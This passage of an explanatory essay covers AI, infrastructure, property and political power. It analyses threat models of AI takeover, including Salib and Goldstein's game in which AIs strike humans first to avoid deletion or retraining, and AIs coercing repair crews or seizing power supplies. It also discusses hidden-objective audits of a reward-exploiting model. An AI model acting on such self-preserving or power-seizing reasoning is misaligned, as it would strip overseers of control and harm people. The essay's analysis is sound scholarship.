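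Texas also had reasons for restraint. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* (2026) reports that the state gives data centre developers about $1 billion a year in tax breaks, and that Abbott had called Texas the epicentre of American AI less than a year earlier. He was running for re-election while data centres were losing public support. New York had gone further in July, halting similar projects for a year.

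The easiest way around the Texas order was to install gas turbines next to the data centre. A company that did this would depend less on the grid but more on a pipeline company to deliver the gas, one of the few manufacturers of large turbines to sell and service them, and a state agency to approve the emissions. To ensure that no one could refuse it, the company would have to control all of these too.

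### What infrastructure still needs from people

In 2026 no AI company or AI system comes close to passing the refusal test. Chips are probably the hardest part. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it prints their finest details with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries, and ASML's engineers help keep it running. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable the machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. An army that captured the factories might therefore be unable to use them.

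AI developers also depend on companies that work with or compete against other developers. Most of Anthropic's spending commitments are for computing capacity, much of which other companies own and operate. A cloud company that cut off a developer would lose a valuable customer, but the developer might lose its whole business.

The physical work still takes a great many people. The United States employs more than 800,000 electricians, and about 1.3 million people serve full-time in its armed forces. Ukraine and Russia have used millions of drones, but people have piloted most of them and chosen most of the targets. Hadshar's comparisons give a sense of how much labour a controller would have to replace: the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate.

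AI systems could control software much sooner than they could do without this workforce. An AI system that ran a power grid might be able to black out a city in seconds, but it would still need a human crew to replace a damaged transformer, and a factory might take two years or more to deliver a new one. The system could pay the crew, or it could threaten to cut off their families' electricity. An AI system, or its owner, might therefore be very hard to refuse even while robots were still bad at repairs.

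Money could still matter between rival groups, even after machines had learned to do the repairs. Suppose one group's machines made all the advanced chips and another group's ran most of the power stations. Each group could command its own machines without paying them, but would still have to trade or fight for what the other controlled. A rich third party might also have something to offer one of them. A group could rely entirely on command instead of buying things only if it controlled everything it needed, or could easily take the rest from its rivals.

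## Would human property survive if AI systems held the power?

AI systems that controlled everything they needed could take whatever people still owned, because nobody could enforce a court order against them. But several writers argue that respecting human property would be in the systems' own interest, even if they cared nothing for people.

### Humans as retirees

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a reply to people who thought it most important to give future machines the right values. He compares the problem to choosing a country to live in. Most people would look for a place where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap and the law protected them from theft and violence, rather than survey the residents' moral opinions. Once machines were far more capable than people, people would be more like retirees choosing a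 country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought that if the machines kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their investments even though they no longer ran the world.

The survival of human property would depend heavily on AI systems applying the same law to everyone. Human workers let retirees keep an income they no longer earn partly because they have retired relatives and most expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would need some other reason to do the same for people.

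### Attack or trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) offers a reason based on trade. It considers AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and whose goals differ somewhat from their owners' goals. An owner may delete or retrain such a system at any time, and would often want to, because a system that shares 80% of the owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40%. The system therefore has a reason to disable people before they disable it, and people who expect this have a reason to strike first.

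The authors, a law professor and a philosopher, describe the situation as a game with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are invented and only their order matters. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for the humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

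A treaty would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. Threatening to punish the AIs would not help either, since they already expect people to delete them.

Salib and Goldstein also consider a basic right for AIs not to be needlessly deleted or retrained. Suppose this right gave obedient AIs 1,500 and left the humans who exploited them with 3,500. The AIs would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and the humans would rather exploit them than leave them alone for 3,000. But if exploiting obedient AIs were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 of it to stop the AIs rebelling. That would leave them with 2,999 at most, less than they would get by leaving the AIs alone. People could also withdraw the right whenever it became a burden.

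Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and make another deal the next day. Courts can enforce deals of that size. In the model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, while a successful attack still brings 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, so trading is worth more than attacking.

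The result depends on how much the players care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of deals needed to make trade the better choice. But it could also mean that no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth d times as much as the one before, where d is less than 1, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. An AI that made a deal every day could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade, but with one deal a year, it would have to discount the future by less than 0.06% a year.

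Each side also has to trust the other. Even when trading is worth more than attacking, a player who expects an attack should strike first and get 1,000 instead of nothing. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, and it thinks that people will keep the peace with probability q. On average, trading is worth 6,000q and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so the AI should trade only if q is more than one half. If trade were worth 14,000, q would only have to be more than one tenth. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs legal rights would help, because it would show that people meant to trade.

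They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But these groups could all gain from one another, and the argument is weaker if people have little to sell to AI systems.

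### How much patience does peace require?

A standard result about repeated games shows how much weaker it becomes. Let R be what an AI gets from each round of trade, T what it gets in the round when it attacks, and P what it gets in each round of the conflict that follows. Trading forever is worth R/(1 − d). Attacking is worth T + dP/(1 − d), because the AI gains T once and then has to live with the conflict. Trading is at least as good when

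d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

If T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, d must be at least 0.5 for trade to continue, so even a rather impatient AI would keep trading. If people came to have so little to offer that R fell to 1.2, d would have to be at least 0.95. If trade became worth no more than conflict, any AI that discounted the future at all would attack.

This condition assumes that people can keep fighting back. A decisive attack ends the conflict, so P no longer applies. The AI might then get 5 in every later round by using what it had captured, which is better for it than 3 however much it cares about the future.

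Patience could make an attack more attractive. Suppose an attack costs the AI 50 once and permanently raises its income from 3 to 5 per period. The extra income is worth 2/(1 − d), where d is the AI's discount factor. This exceeds 50 only if d is above 0.96, so only a very patient AI would attack.

In Salib and Goldstein's game, an attacker gets a one-time payoff of 5,000, while trade keeps creating new value. But an AI that captured the world's data centres and power stations could keep producing things with them. By attacking, it would lose only the value that people would have added.

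### What could people still offer?

People's work might still be worth paying for even if AIs were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays Betty, a slower accountant, $300 to do it, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI short of computing power might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so it could use that power for something it valued more.

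This works only if human workers don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People need energy, though not advanced chips. An AI short of energy would maintain its own servers, seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it. Restrepo's limit on wages would apply even if the AI were short of chips instead, so if computing became very cheap, the AI might still gain from hiring people, but too little to make keeping the peace worthwhile.

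AIs could also trade with people for resources such as land, but this trade would stop once the AIs had bought what they wanted. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left to offer, and that some AI systems might be too powerful to need anything from people or fear them.

### Fear of being next

Hanson's retirees need protection that doesn't depend on their work. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi says that AIs would respect human property because they would want to keep their own. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

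Assadi's main example is Alaska. Leaving out federal land, its property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it all, and they would easily win a war, yet they leave it alone. Assadi thinks this is partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but mainly because people everywhere would stop trusting property rights if a whole state could lose everything. They would have less reason to work or invest, and everyone would be poorer. An AI that helped take humans' property would have the same reason to worry that its own might be taken next.

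He supports this with the history of War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of seizing industry and grain and banning private trade between 1918 and 1921. In a 2026 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that Russia's industrial output fell by 80% and its grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so the policy can't have caused the whole decline. More importantly, the Bolsheviks were taking property from the people who grew the food. Taking property from people who only collect an income from it might do much less damage.

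A society can take one group's property without making other owners feel unsafe if everyone can see where the line is. Between 1947 and 1950, the Japanese government forced landlords to sell about a third of the country's farmland, for payments that inflation had made almost worthless, and resold it to the tenants. Other owners kept investing, and Japan soon had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world. When the United States abolished slavery in 1865, slaveholders lost what they had counted as about $3 billion of property, with almost no compensation, but owners of railways and factories had little reason to think they would be next. Taking property only from humans would also draw a very clear line.

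The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised a similar objection, suggesting that AIs could agree to rob only those who did no useful work. Assadi replied that most AIs will eventually be in that position because better models will replace them. An obsolete AI living on its savings would have as much to fear from such a rule as a human would. Some AIs might never become obsolete, but they could still depend on weaker ones, which might demand higher wages or even blow up their own data centres if they expected to lose everything.

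This is Assadi's best argument, because it describes AIs as expecting something like human old age. But it applies only to AIs that save and care what happens to their savings after they stop working. An AI that expected regular upgrades, or was happy for its successor to inherit everything, would have less to worry about.

Respect for property could also break down after a single theft. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of trying to rob humans, and that others would be more willing to join in once one had started. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be 63%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might stop each other to protect the whole system.

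Companies would also have little reason to pay for training AIs that could keep their own wages. Assadi sees this as an advantage, because companies would have to build AIs that wanted to pay them back, which would reward progress on alignment. Filan suggested that the proposal might amount to a pause in AI development, and Assadi accepted in the AXRP interview that it would work like one if alignment turned out to be hard. As a compromise, he suggested that the company could own a share of each AI's future income.

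Assadi strongly supports property rights for AIs, but he doesn't claim they would restrain a single AI that quickly outgrew the rest of the world, since it would have nobody to fear. He guesses that the risk of human extinction or enslavement is about 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### Law among the machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AIs may need law without needing it to cover people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that one AI could rob humans without giving other AIs any reason to distrust it, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hens without getting a reputation as a thief.

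Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and the final say on all big decisions. Nobody could predict exactly how the human residents would take over, but it would be surprising if the mice were still in charge years later. They think that a world in which people owned nearly everything and much more capable AIs did all the work would be just as unstable.

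AIs may also be able to trust one another in ways people can't. They might inspect each other's minds for signs of dishonesty, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. People couldn't join such an arrangement because they couldn't tell an honest design from a trick. This is a serious problem for Assadi's argument, because an AI that could check directly whether another would steal from it wouldn't need to judge by how the other had treated humans.

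Assadi doubts that AIs will be able to trust each other so completely. Neural networks are hard to understand even for the AIs that run on them, and one partner could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to check. Nobody knows whether that is possible, and today's systems are weak evidence of what much more advanced ones could do.

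Assadi borrows an argument about animals from the AI researcher Katja Grace. Ants could do useful jobs for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, but we can't explain the deal to them. Humans can understand an offer, so AIs could trade with us even if they also had far more complicated arrangements among themselves. Similarly, Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man who sells ice cream on the beach, even though he may not understand how Amazon works.

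The ice cream seller shows that people don't need to understand an economy to own something in it. But police and courts that Amazon doesn't control also protect him. If Amazon ran the police, whether he kept his cart would depend on Amazon.

Filan pointed out in the AXRP interview that people may already have a reason to treat weaker creatures well, since future AIs might learn from their example, yet most people still eat pigs. Assadi answered that animals don't respect each other's right to life, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat humans. But Filan had the impression that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians either, even though they have thought about it a great deal. This suggests that the fear of someday being treated the same way may not change people's behaviour much.

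### What conquerors took

Assadi and his critics disagree about what history shows about encounters between people with very unequal weapons. Assadi thinks conquerors have rarely taken everything. In the AXRP interview, he noted that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles and that the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. The Mongols reportedly planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their farms into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

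But these conquerors needed the people they conquered. The Spanish kept Aztec nobles in place because they made Mexico easier to govern, and the Mongols wanted Chinese farmers to keep producing. Humans who did no useful work would not have this protection. A closer comparison would be places where newcomers wanted the land and had little use for the people living on it.

The Cherokee lived in such a place, in the south-eastern United States. Assadi argues that their removal was irrational as well as unjust. President Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and the United States could acquire the rest. The Cherokee did this successfully, but President Andrew Jackson abandoned the policy. Assadi blames the removal on racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He thinks that breaking its promises badly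 harmed the United States, because it gave tribes further west more reason to fight instead of negotiating.

Those wars were costly, but the example still counts against his theory. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and won a Supreme Court case against Georgia in 1832. That year Georgia began giving their land to white settlers by lottery. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees to leave for what is now Oklahoma, and perhaps 4,000 died. The lottery winners got legal titles to the land, and white Georgians' property remained as secure as before. As Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, the settlers upheld the law among themselves while robbing people outside their group.

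Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which taking everything may have benefited the takers. British settlers arrived in 1803 and wanted much of the island for sheep. By the mid-1830s, after years of killings and disease, only about 200 of the several thousand Aboriginal inhabitants were left in the settlement on Flinders Island where the British had moved them. Assadi argues that AI might be different because the gap in technology in Tasmania was enormous from the beginning, whereas AIs are becoming more capable gradually, and because the settlers and the Tasmanians had never shared a system of property.

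He also makes the doubtful claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The colonial government's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, travelled the island for years and persuaded many of the survivors to leave. In 1846 a group of them petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country by agreement and were not prisoners. The British could make promises to the Tasmanians, but the Tasmanians had no way to enforce them. The Tasmanians also did not die out completely, since many Aboriginal people in Tasmania today are descended from them.

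Assadi is right that a slow change gives people more time to make AIs part of a shared legal system. But the Cherokee had decades to adapt to American law, and the law failed to protect them once their neighbours wanted the land badly enough. History suggests that being useful or dangerous protects property better than legal status alone.

### Losing wealth without theft

Even if nobody stole anything, humans could lose most of their share of the world's wealth. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compares people living off AI companies to the landed aristocrats of Europe before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the state, so they were well placed to make the huge investments that the new industries needed. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force.

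Millidge thinks this happened partly because capital shifted from land to factories and railways. Most of the growth was in new firms, many of which expanded by reinvesting their profits and never needed much money from the old rich. A landlord knew what a field would yield, so he could charge a farmer nearly all of it in rent. But he didn't know what a factory on the same site would earn, so the industrialist kept more of the profit. Even landowners who invested in industry had to rely on managers who understood the business better than they did.

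AI systems could gain wealth from humans in similar ways if they could own property. They might start new kinds of business that human investors didn't understand, and keep some of the profits. Even small losses would add up. Suppose people begin by owning everything and the economy then doubles ten times, while AI systems keep some of the gains on capital owned by humans and all the gains on their own. The human share of wealth would shrink with each doubling.

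| Part of the gains on human capital that AIs keep | Growth in human wealth | Human share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 974-fold | 95% |
| 10% | 613-fold | 60% |
| 50% | 58-fold | 6% |

The decline of Britain's aristocrats took longer than Millidge's argument might suggest. In the 1870s, a century after the first cotton mills, fewer than 7,000 people still owned about four-fifths of the land in the British Isles. W. D. Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that landowners made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880. Cheap American grain then helped cut the price of wheat by more than half, which reduced the rents farmers could pay. Some landowners did very well out of the new economy because they had coal under their fields or owned land where cities were growing. The Grosvenor family, which owned much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, is still among the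 richest in Britain.

Politics also played a large part in the decline. Parliament gave more people the vote, took away the House of Lords' power to block laws, and raised the top tax rate on inherited estates from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919. The aristocrats lost control of the state to people whose work and taxes the state depended on. AIs would have to gain political power before they could tax humans in the same way.

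An even bigger difference is that industrialists could own their factories, while AI systems generally can't own anything today. If that continued, the profits from new AI businesses would go to human founders and investors. Some families would overtake others in wealth, as they did in the Industrial Revolution, but humans as a group would lose nothing. Investing in new industries is also easier now than in 1800, when an investor in a failed British business could be liable for all its debts. Still, early investors often get much of the growth before the public can invest, as Anthropic's did.

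Millidge admits that companies have little reason to build AIs that work for themselves. He thinks such systems are more likely to come from mistakes, from malicious people, or from companies gradually giving their AIs more freedom. He proposes preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

This conflicts with the proposals to give AIs property rights. Rights that made AIs less likely to steal would also let them earn, save and eventually own most of the economy. Assadi accepts this, and told AXRP that AIs will probably control most property whatever people do. Salib and Goldstein would slow the process by denying AIs the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They leave open whether AIs should be able to vote or donate to political campaigns.

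### Does a smaller share matter?

People could remain well off even if AIs owned most of the world's wealth. In the last row of the table, humans own 6% of everything but are 58 times richer than at the start. Millidge thinks almost everyone could live in "incredible richness and abundance" while the human share of the economy fell towards zero. This resembles the comfortable retirement that Hanson imagined.

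The human share of wealth matters more for land and other things that stay scarce, because humans with 6% of it would be bidding against AIs with the other 94%. Millidge worries that AIs could price people out of energy or other things they need to live. People who already owned land and power stations would be safer, as long as they didn't have to sell.

A smaller share would also buy less political influence. But Millidge expects humans to keep political power longer than economic power, and to use it to redistribute some of the wealth that AIs create. This would require AIs to keep obeying laws made by people whose money and labour they no longer needed.

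Human property might be less worth stealing if humans owned a smaller share of the economy. Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, of which the weaker AIs produce 40. If stealing from humans made those AIs trust the law less and work 10% less, output would fall by 4 a year. That loss might be enough to deter the theft of human property that earned 2 a year, but probably not property that earned 50.

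## What could stop economic dominance from becoming political control?

Courts, armies and governments still depend on people, so people can still decide what AI owners may do with their wealth. Some proposals would spread the income from AI so that no small group receives most of it. Others would make policy harder to buy, or would stop whoever controls the AI systems from using them to seize power.

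### Who would control the capital?

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the main proposals for sharing out income after AGI. It examines who would control the capital that produces this income and leaves aside how a government would raise the money.

| Option | What citizens receive | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | The owners |
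| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | The owners, whom the state can tax and regulate |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state holds | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Citizens, through shareholder votes |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines or buildings of their own, with a device to direct, stop or destroy them | Citizens, directly |

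A further option, universal basic services, would provide things such as food and housing free instead of paying cash.

Musk, Khosla and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton support a basic income, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could cut the payments. Shares in AI companies are somewhat safer, because if a company moves abroad, its shareholders can still vote and collect dividends, even though the government may be unable to tax it.

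People could use a cash income to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that the state should hand out shares itself. Trammell and Ho reply that people used to living on wages might save too little, and that a large fund can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including people who would have preferred the cash, from the richest owners.

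A government would probably have to stop people from selling their shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for very little, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry, although later rigged auctions caused a lot of that concentration.

Kill switches on data centres would give people something like the power to strike. If every American could turn off an equal share of the country's data centres, a tenth of the population could shut down a tenth of the computing. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly. A hacker might trigger millions of switches at once, and owners could build new machines without them.

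### Taxes, promises and public funds

One way to pay for redistribution is a tax on AI use. Companies bill customers for AI by the token, a small piece of text, and Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on those bills. A 10% surcharge on $1,000 of AI services would raise $100 for the government of the country where the customer is. Greece or Argentina could therefore collect the tax without a leading AI company of its own.

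The tax would not raise much yet. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $108 billion a year at their latest quarterly pace, so a 10% tax on all of that worldwide would bring in $10.8 billion, or $32 for each American. The actual tax would raise less, because Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI that businesses use to make other products.

To prevent cheating, the cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens themselves. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the developer's systems. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet made the first two methods reliable. A company that ran its own models on its own chips could avoid the cloud companies, so governments might also need a register of advanced chips.

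AI companies might move to avoid the tax or pass the cost on to customers. The United States might also retaliate, as it threatened to do when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could resist this pressure better than one country alone. But Irwin and colleagues intend the tax for an economy in which people are still the main consumers. If AI systems mostly bought from one another, a tax on what people consumed would miss most of the economy.

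Companies could also promise in advance to share extraordinary profits, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Suppose a company agreed to give away 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world GDP (1% is about $1.18 trillion today). If it made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe $164 billion. No company is close to earning that much, so signing costs almost nothing today, which may be the best reason to expect companies to agree.

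But a promise that costs nothing now could become very expensive to keep, and OpenAI has already dropped its cap on investors' returns. A contract that outsiders could enforce would be harder to escape, as long as the courts could still make such a rich company obey. The clause would also leave the company in charge of its machines.

A public fund that owned shares in AI companies would let the state collect part of their profits. President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have both shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would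 give every American more than $1,000.

Sam Altman has proposed a much smaller fund. Hill and Menke write in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that six companies would give the government 5% stakes worth about $800 billion in total. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose by 10% a year, it would receive $1.4 trillion over a decade, after which the fund would be empty. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose investment returns now contribute more to the national budget than oil does.

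Anthropic has promised a new fund 5% of its shares, worth almost $90 billion at their first-day closing price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund will receive more shares if the company's value rises enough, and is not allowed to spend its shares on lobbying or political donations. Because Anthropic will own the fund, this is closer to philanthropy than to public ownership. Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public. He has promised one SpaceX share, worth about $150, to every American child, though TechRadar's *AI companies don't know how to fix the problems they're creating* expresses doubt that he will follow through.

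### What would a 10% stake pay?

Suppose a US fund owned 10% of AI capital and paid out all its income equally. Each person would receive

0.1 × k × Y / N

where Y is US GDP, k is the share of GDP that goes to the owners of AI capital, and N is the population, about 340 million. Sanders's figures imply that the largest AI companies are worth $14 trillion, and a 5% return on that would be $700 billion a year, or 2.3% of GDP. The other two rows in this table are invented.

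| Scenario | GDP | Share going to AI capital | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current valuations | $30 trillion | 2.3% | about $200 |
| AI doubles the economy | $60 trillion | 20% | about $3,500 |
| Machines do most work | $300 trillion | 60% | about $53,000 |

The fund would pay little while most people still had wages, and much more if they lost them.

However, a fund that paid out all its income would not keep its 10% share for long. If the other owners reinvested enough to grow their holdings by 10% a year, the fund's share would fall to about 1% after 25 years. To keep its share, the fund would have to reinvest some of its income too, which would mean smaller payments at first.

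Even if the fund paid every citizen $53,000, the private owners of the other 90% would have nine times as much to spend on politics as all those payments combined.

### Making policy harder to buy

Disclosure is the least burdensome way to weaken the political influence of money. Voters and journalists can't judge a campaign properly if they don't know who paid for it, and both main AI spending networks have nonprofit arms that don't have to name their donors. The Supreme Court has accepted disclosure rules for political advertising, but Senate Republicans have repeatedly blocked Democratic bills to extend them to more groups. Disclosure also helps only if voters notice the names and care about them.

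Public campaign finance gives candidates another source of money. Since 2017 Seattle has sent eligible residents four $25 vouchers that they can give to local candidates. A national programme that gave $50 in vouchers to each of about 240 million eligible voters would cost $12 billion per election if everyone took part. Fewer than one in ten Seattle residents have used their vouchers, and at that rate the national programme would cost under $1.2 billion. Vouchers could let candidates spend less time pleasing rich donors, but super PACs could still outspend the candidates.

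The Constitution is the main obstacle to limiting that outside spending. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that limits on campaign spending restrict free speech. It allowed Congress to cap donations to candidates, because large gifts could corrupt them, but not independent spending. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) gave companies and unions the same right to spend independently. A lower court then reasoned that donations to groups that only spend independently couldn't corrupt candidates either, which made super PACs possible.

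Congress can't overturn these decisions with an ordinary law. A constitutional amendment needs two-thirds of each chamber and the approval of 38 states, so 13 states could block it. Maine voters approved a $5,000 cap on donations to super PACs in 2024, but a federal judge blocked the law the following year.

Competition law could keep any one company from becoming rich or indispensable enough to dictate policy. Regulators could block mergers like the one in Hadshar's Apex scenario, or make a company that owned both chips and models sell one or the other. Sanders's bill would require large companies to separate their AI businesses from the rest, mainly so the public fund could own a share of the AI businesses.

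There is some evidence that mergers increase political activity. *Political Power and Market Power* (2022), by Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti, found that American companies tended to spend more on lobbying after merging. But breaking companies up might make AI more expensive, and rivals can still lobby together. Many of Leading the Future's donors compete in business but want the same AI laws. Competition law helps most when companies have opposing interests, as OpenAI's president and Anthropic seemed to have in 2026.

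### Checks on the use of machines

To stop a president or company from ordering machines to seize power, governments could require several independent people or institutions to approve the most dangerous uses of AI, such as deploying armed robots inside the country.

Suppose each of three approvers would accept an illegal request 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept it only 0.8% of the time. But if all three relied on the same AI adviser, they might make the same mistake, and the risk could stay near 20%. Requiring more approvals also blocks more legitimate requests. If each approver independently refused 5% of them, together they would block about 14%, which could be disastrous in a war.

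Approval requirements also have to apply to the person at the top. Two American officers must act together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, so neither can start a war alone. But the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. A similar rule for AI would stop a rogue general but not a president who wanted to stay in office illegally.

Developers could also build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. O'Keefe and colleagues argue for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025), partly because an AI agent with no regard for the law would make an ideal henchman. Such a system might refuse to arrest opposition politicians even if the president ordered it to.

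AI weapons designed to refuse unlawful orders would need some way to decide what the law required, and in a constitutional crisis, both sides usually claim to be acting lawfully. A ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law before giving the order. Armed forces may also reject weapons that might refuse an order in battle. Refusals are likely to be most useful against obvious abuses, such as firing on peaceful crowds.

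Outside auditors would check whether the systems followed these rules. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend testing AI systems for secret loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed.

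Auditors therefore need much more access than ordinary customers have, and they need to be independent of the company. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. A public agency could choose and pay the auditors instead, but a government that wanted secretly loyal AI systems might appoint auditors who wouldn't look for them.

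### The California billionaire tax

Politicians or voters must adopt all these measures, and rich people can spend money to prevent that. California's proposed billionaire tax is an example. Voters rejected it as Proposition 40 on 3 November 2026, by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to the Associated Press count in Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

The measure would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare after federal cuts. A healthcare workers' union proposed it and expected it to raise $100 billion. In *Proposition 40*, the California Legislative Analyst's Office predicted that it would raise tens of billions of dollars over several years, with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax.

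Jefferson Public Radio reports that wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million, while the Yes campaign raised $33.5 million. Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave $102 million. According to Ynet's *The ‘Avengers’ won*, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor John Doerr each gave about $40 million, and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, gave $33 million.

The $378 million was a lot to spend on a state ballot measure but little compared with the tax. If the tax would have raised $100 billion, the spending was worthwhile for the donors as a group if it cut the chance of the tax passing by 0.4 percentage points. If the tax would have raised only $30 billion, 1.3 points would have been enough. Each donor might still have preferred to let others pay, but about two dozen of them or their representatives held weekly calls and urged one another to give more.

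The donors also paid for rival ballot measures, which forced the union to spend most of its available funds on gathering signatures, according to Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*. That left the union little money to answer advertisements claiming that the tax threatened ordinary people's retirement savings. Proposition 40 would generally have exempted pensions and retirement accounts, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 40* in the official voter guide.

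Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires* reports that support for the tax fell as opponents' advertising ran. But Governor Gavin Newsom, his elected successor Xavier Becerra, the largest teachers' union and California's Planned Parenthood affiliates also opposed it. John Matsusaka, an economist who studies ballot measures, told Jefferson Public Radio that money doesn't change people's core values but can exploit uncertainty. He thought voters would listen to the arguments against the tax because Democrats disagreed about it.

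Journalists disclosed the donors' names and the amounts they gave, but this did not save the tax. The campaign knew billionaires were unpopular, so its advertising featured emergency workers and local organisations. Limiting donations was not an option. In 1981 the Supreme Court struck down a $250 cap on donations to ballot campaigns in Berkeley, because such campaigns have no candidate to corrupt.

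Rich people can also influence politicians without paying for advertising. Shackelford says in *Ungovernable billionaires may be our biggest global threat* that Newsom vowed to defeat the proposed state wealth tax after Brin argued with him about it at a party. Newsom had opposed earlier proposals too, so the argument may not have changed his mind.

### Do the remedies have to come first?

The donors also obtained a constitutional barrier to future wealth taxes when voters narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on personal property other than real estate. The ban covers business interests, digital assets and intellectual property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026). Most AI wealth takes one of these forms.

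Proposition 42 also bans retroactive taxes except in an emergency. Proposition 40 would have taxed people who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so that billionaires couldn't avoid the tax by leaving after they saw the result. Brin had moved to Nevada before that date. Under the new rules, a future tax could not use an earlier residency date.

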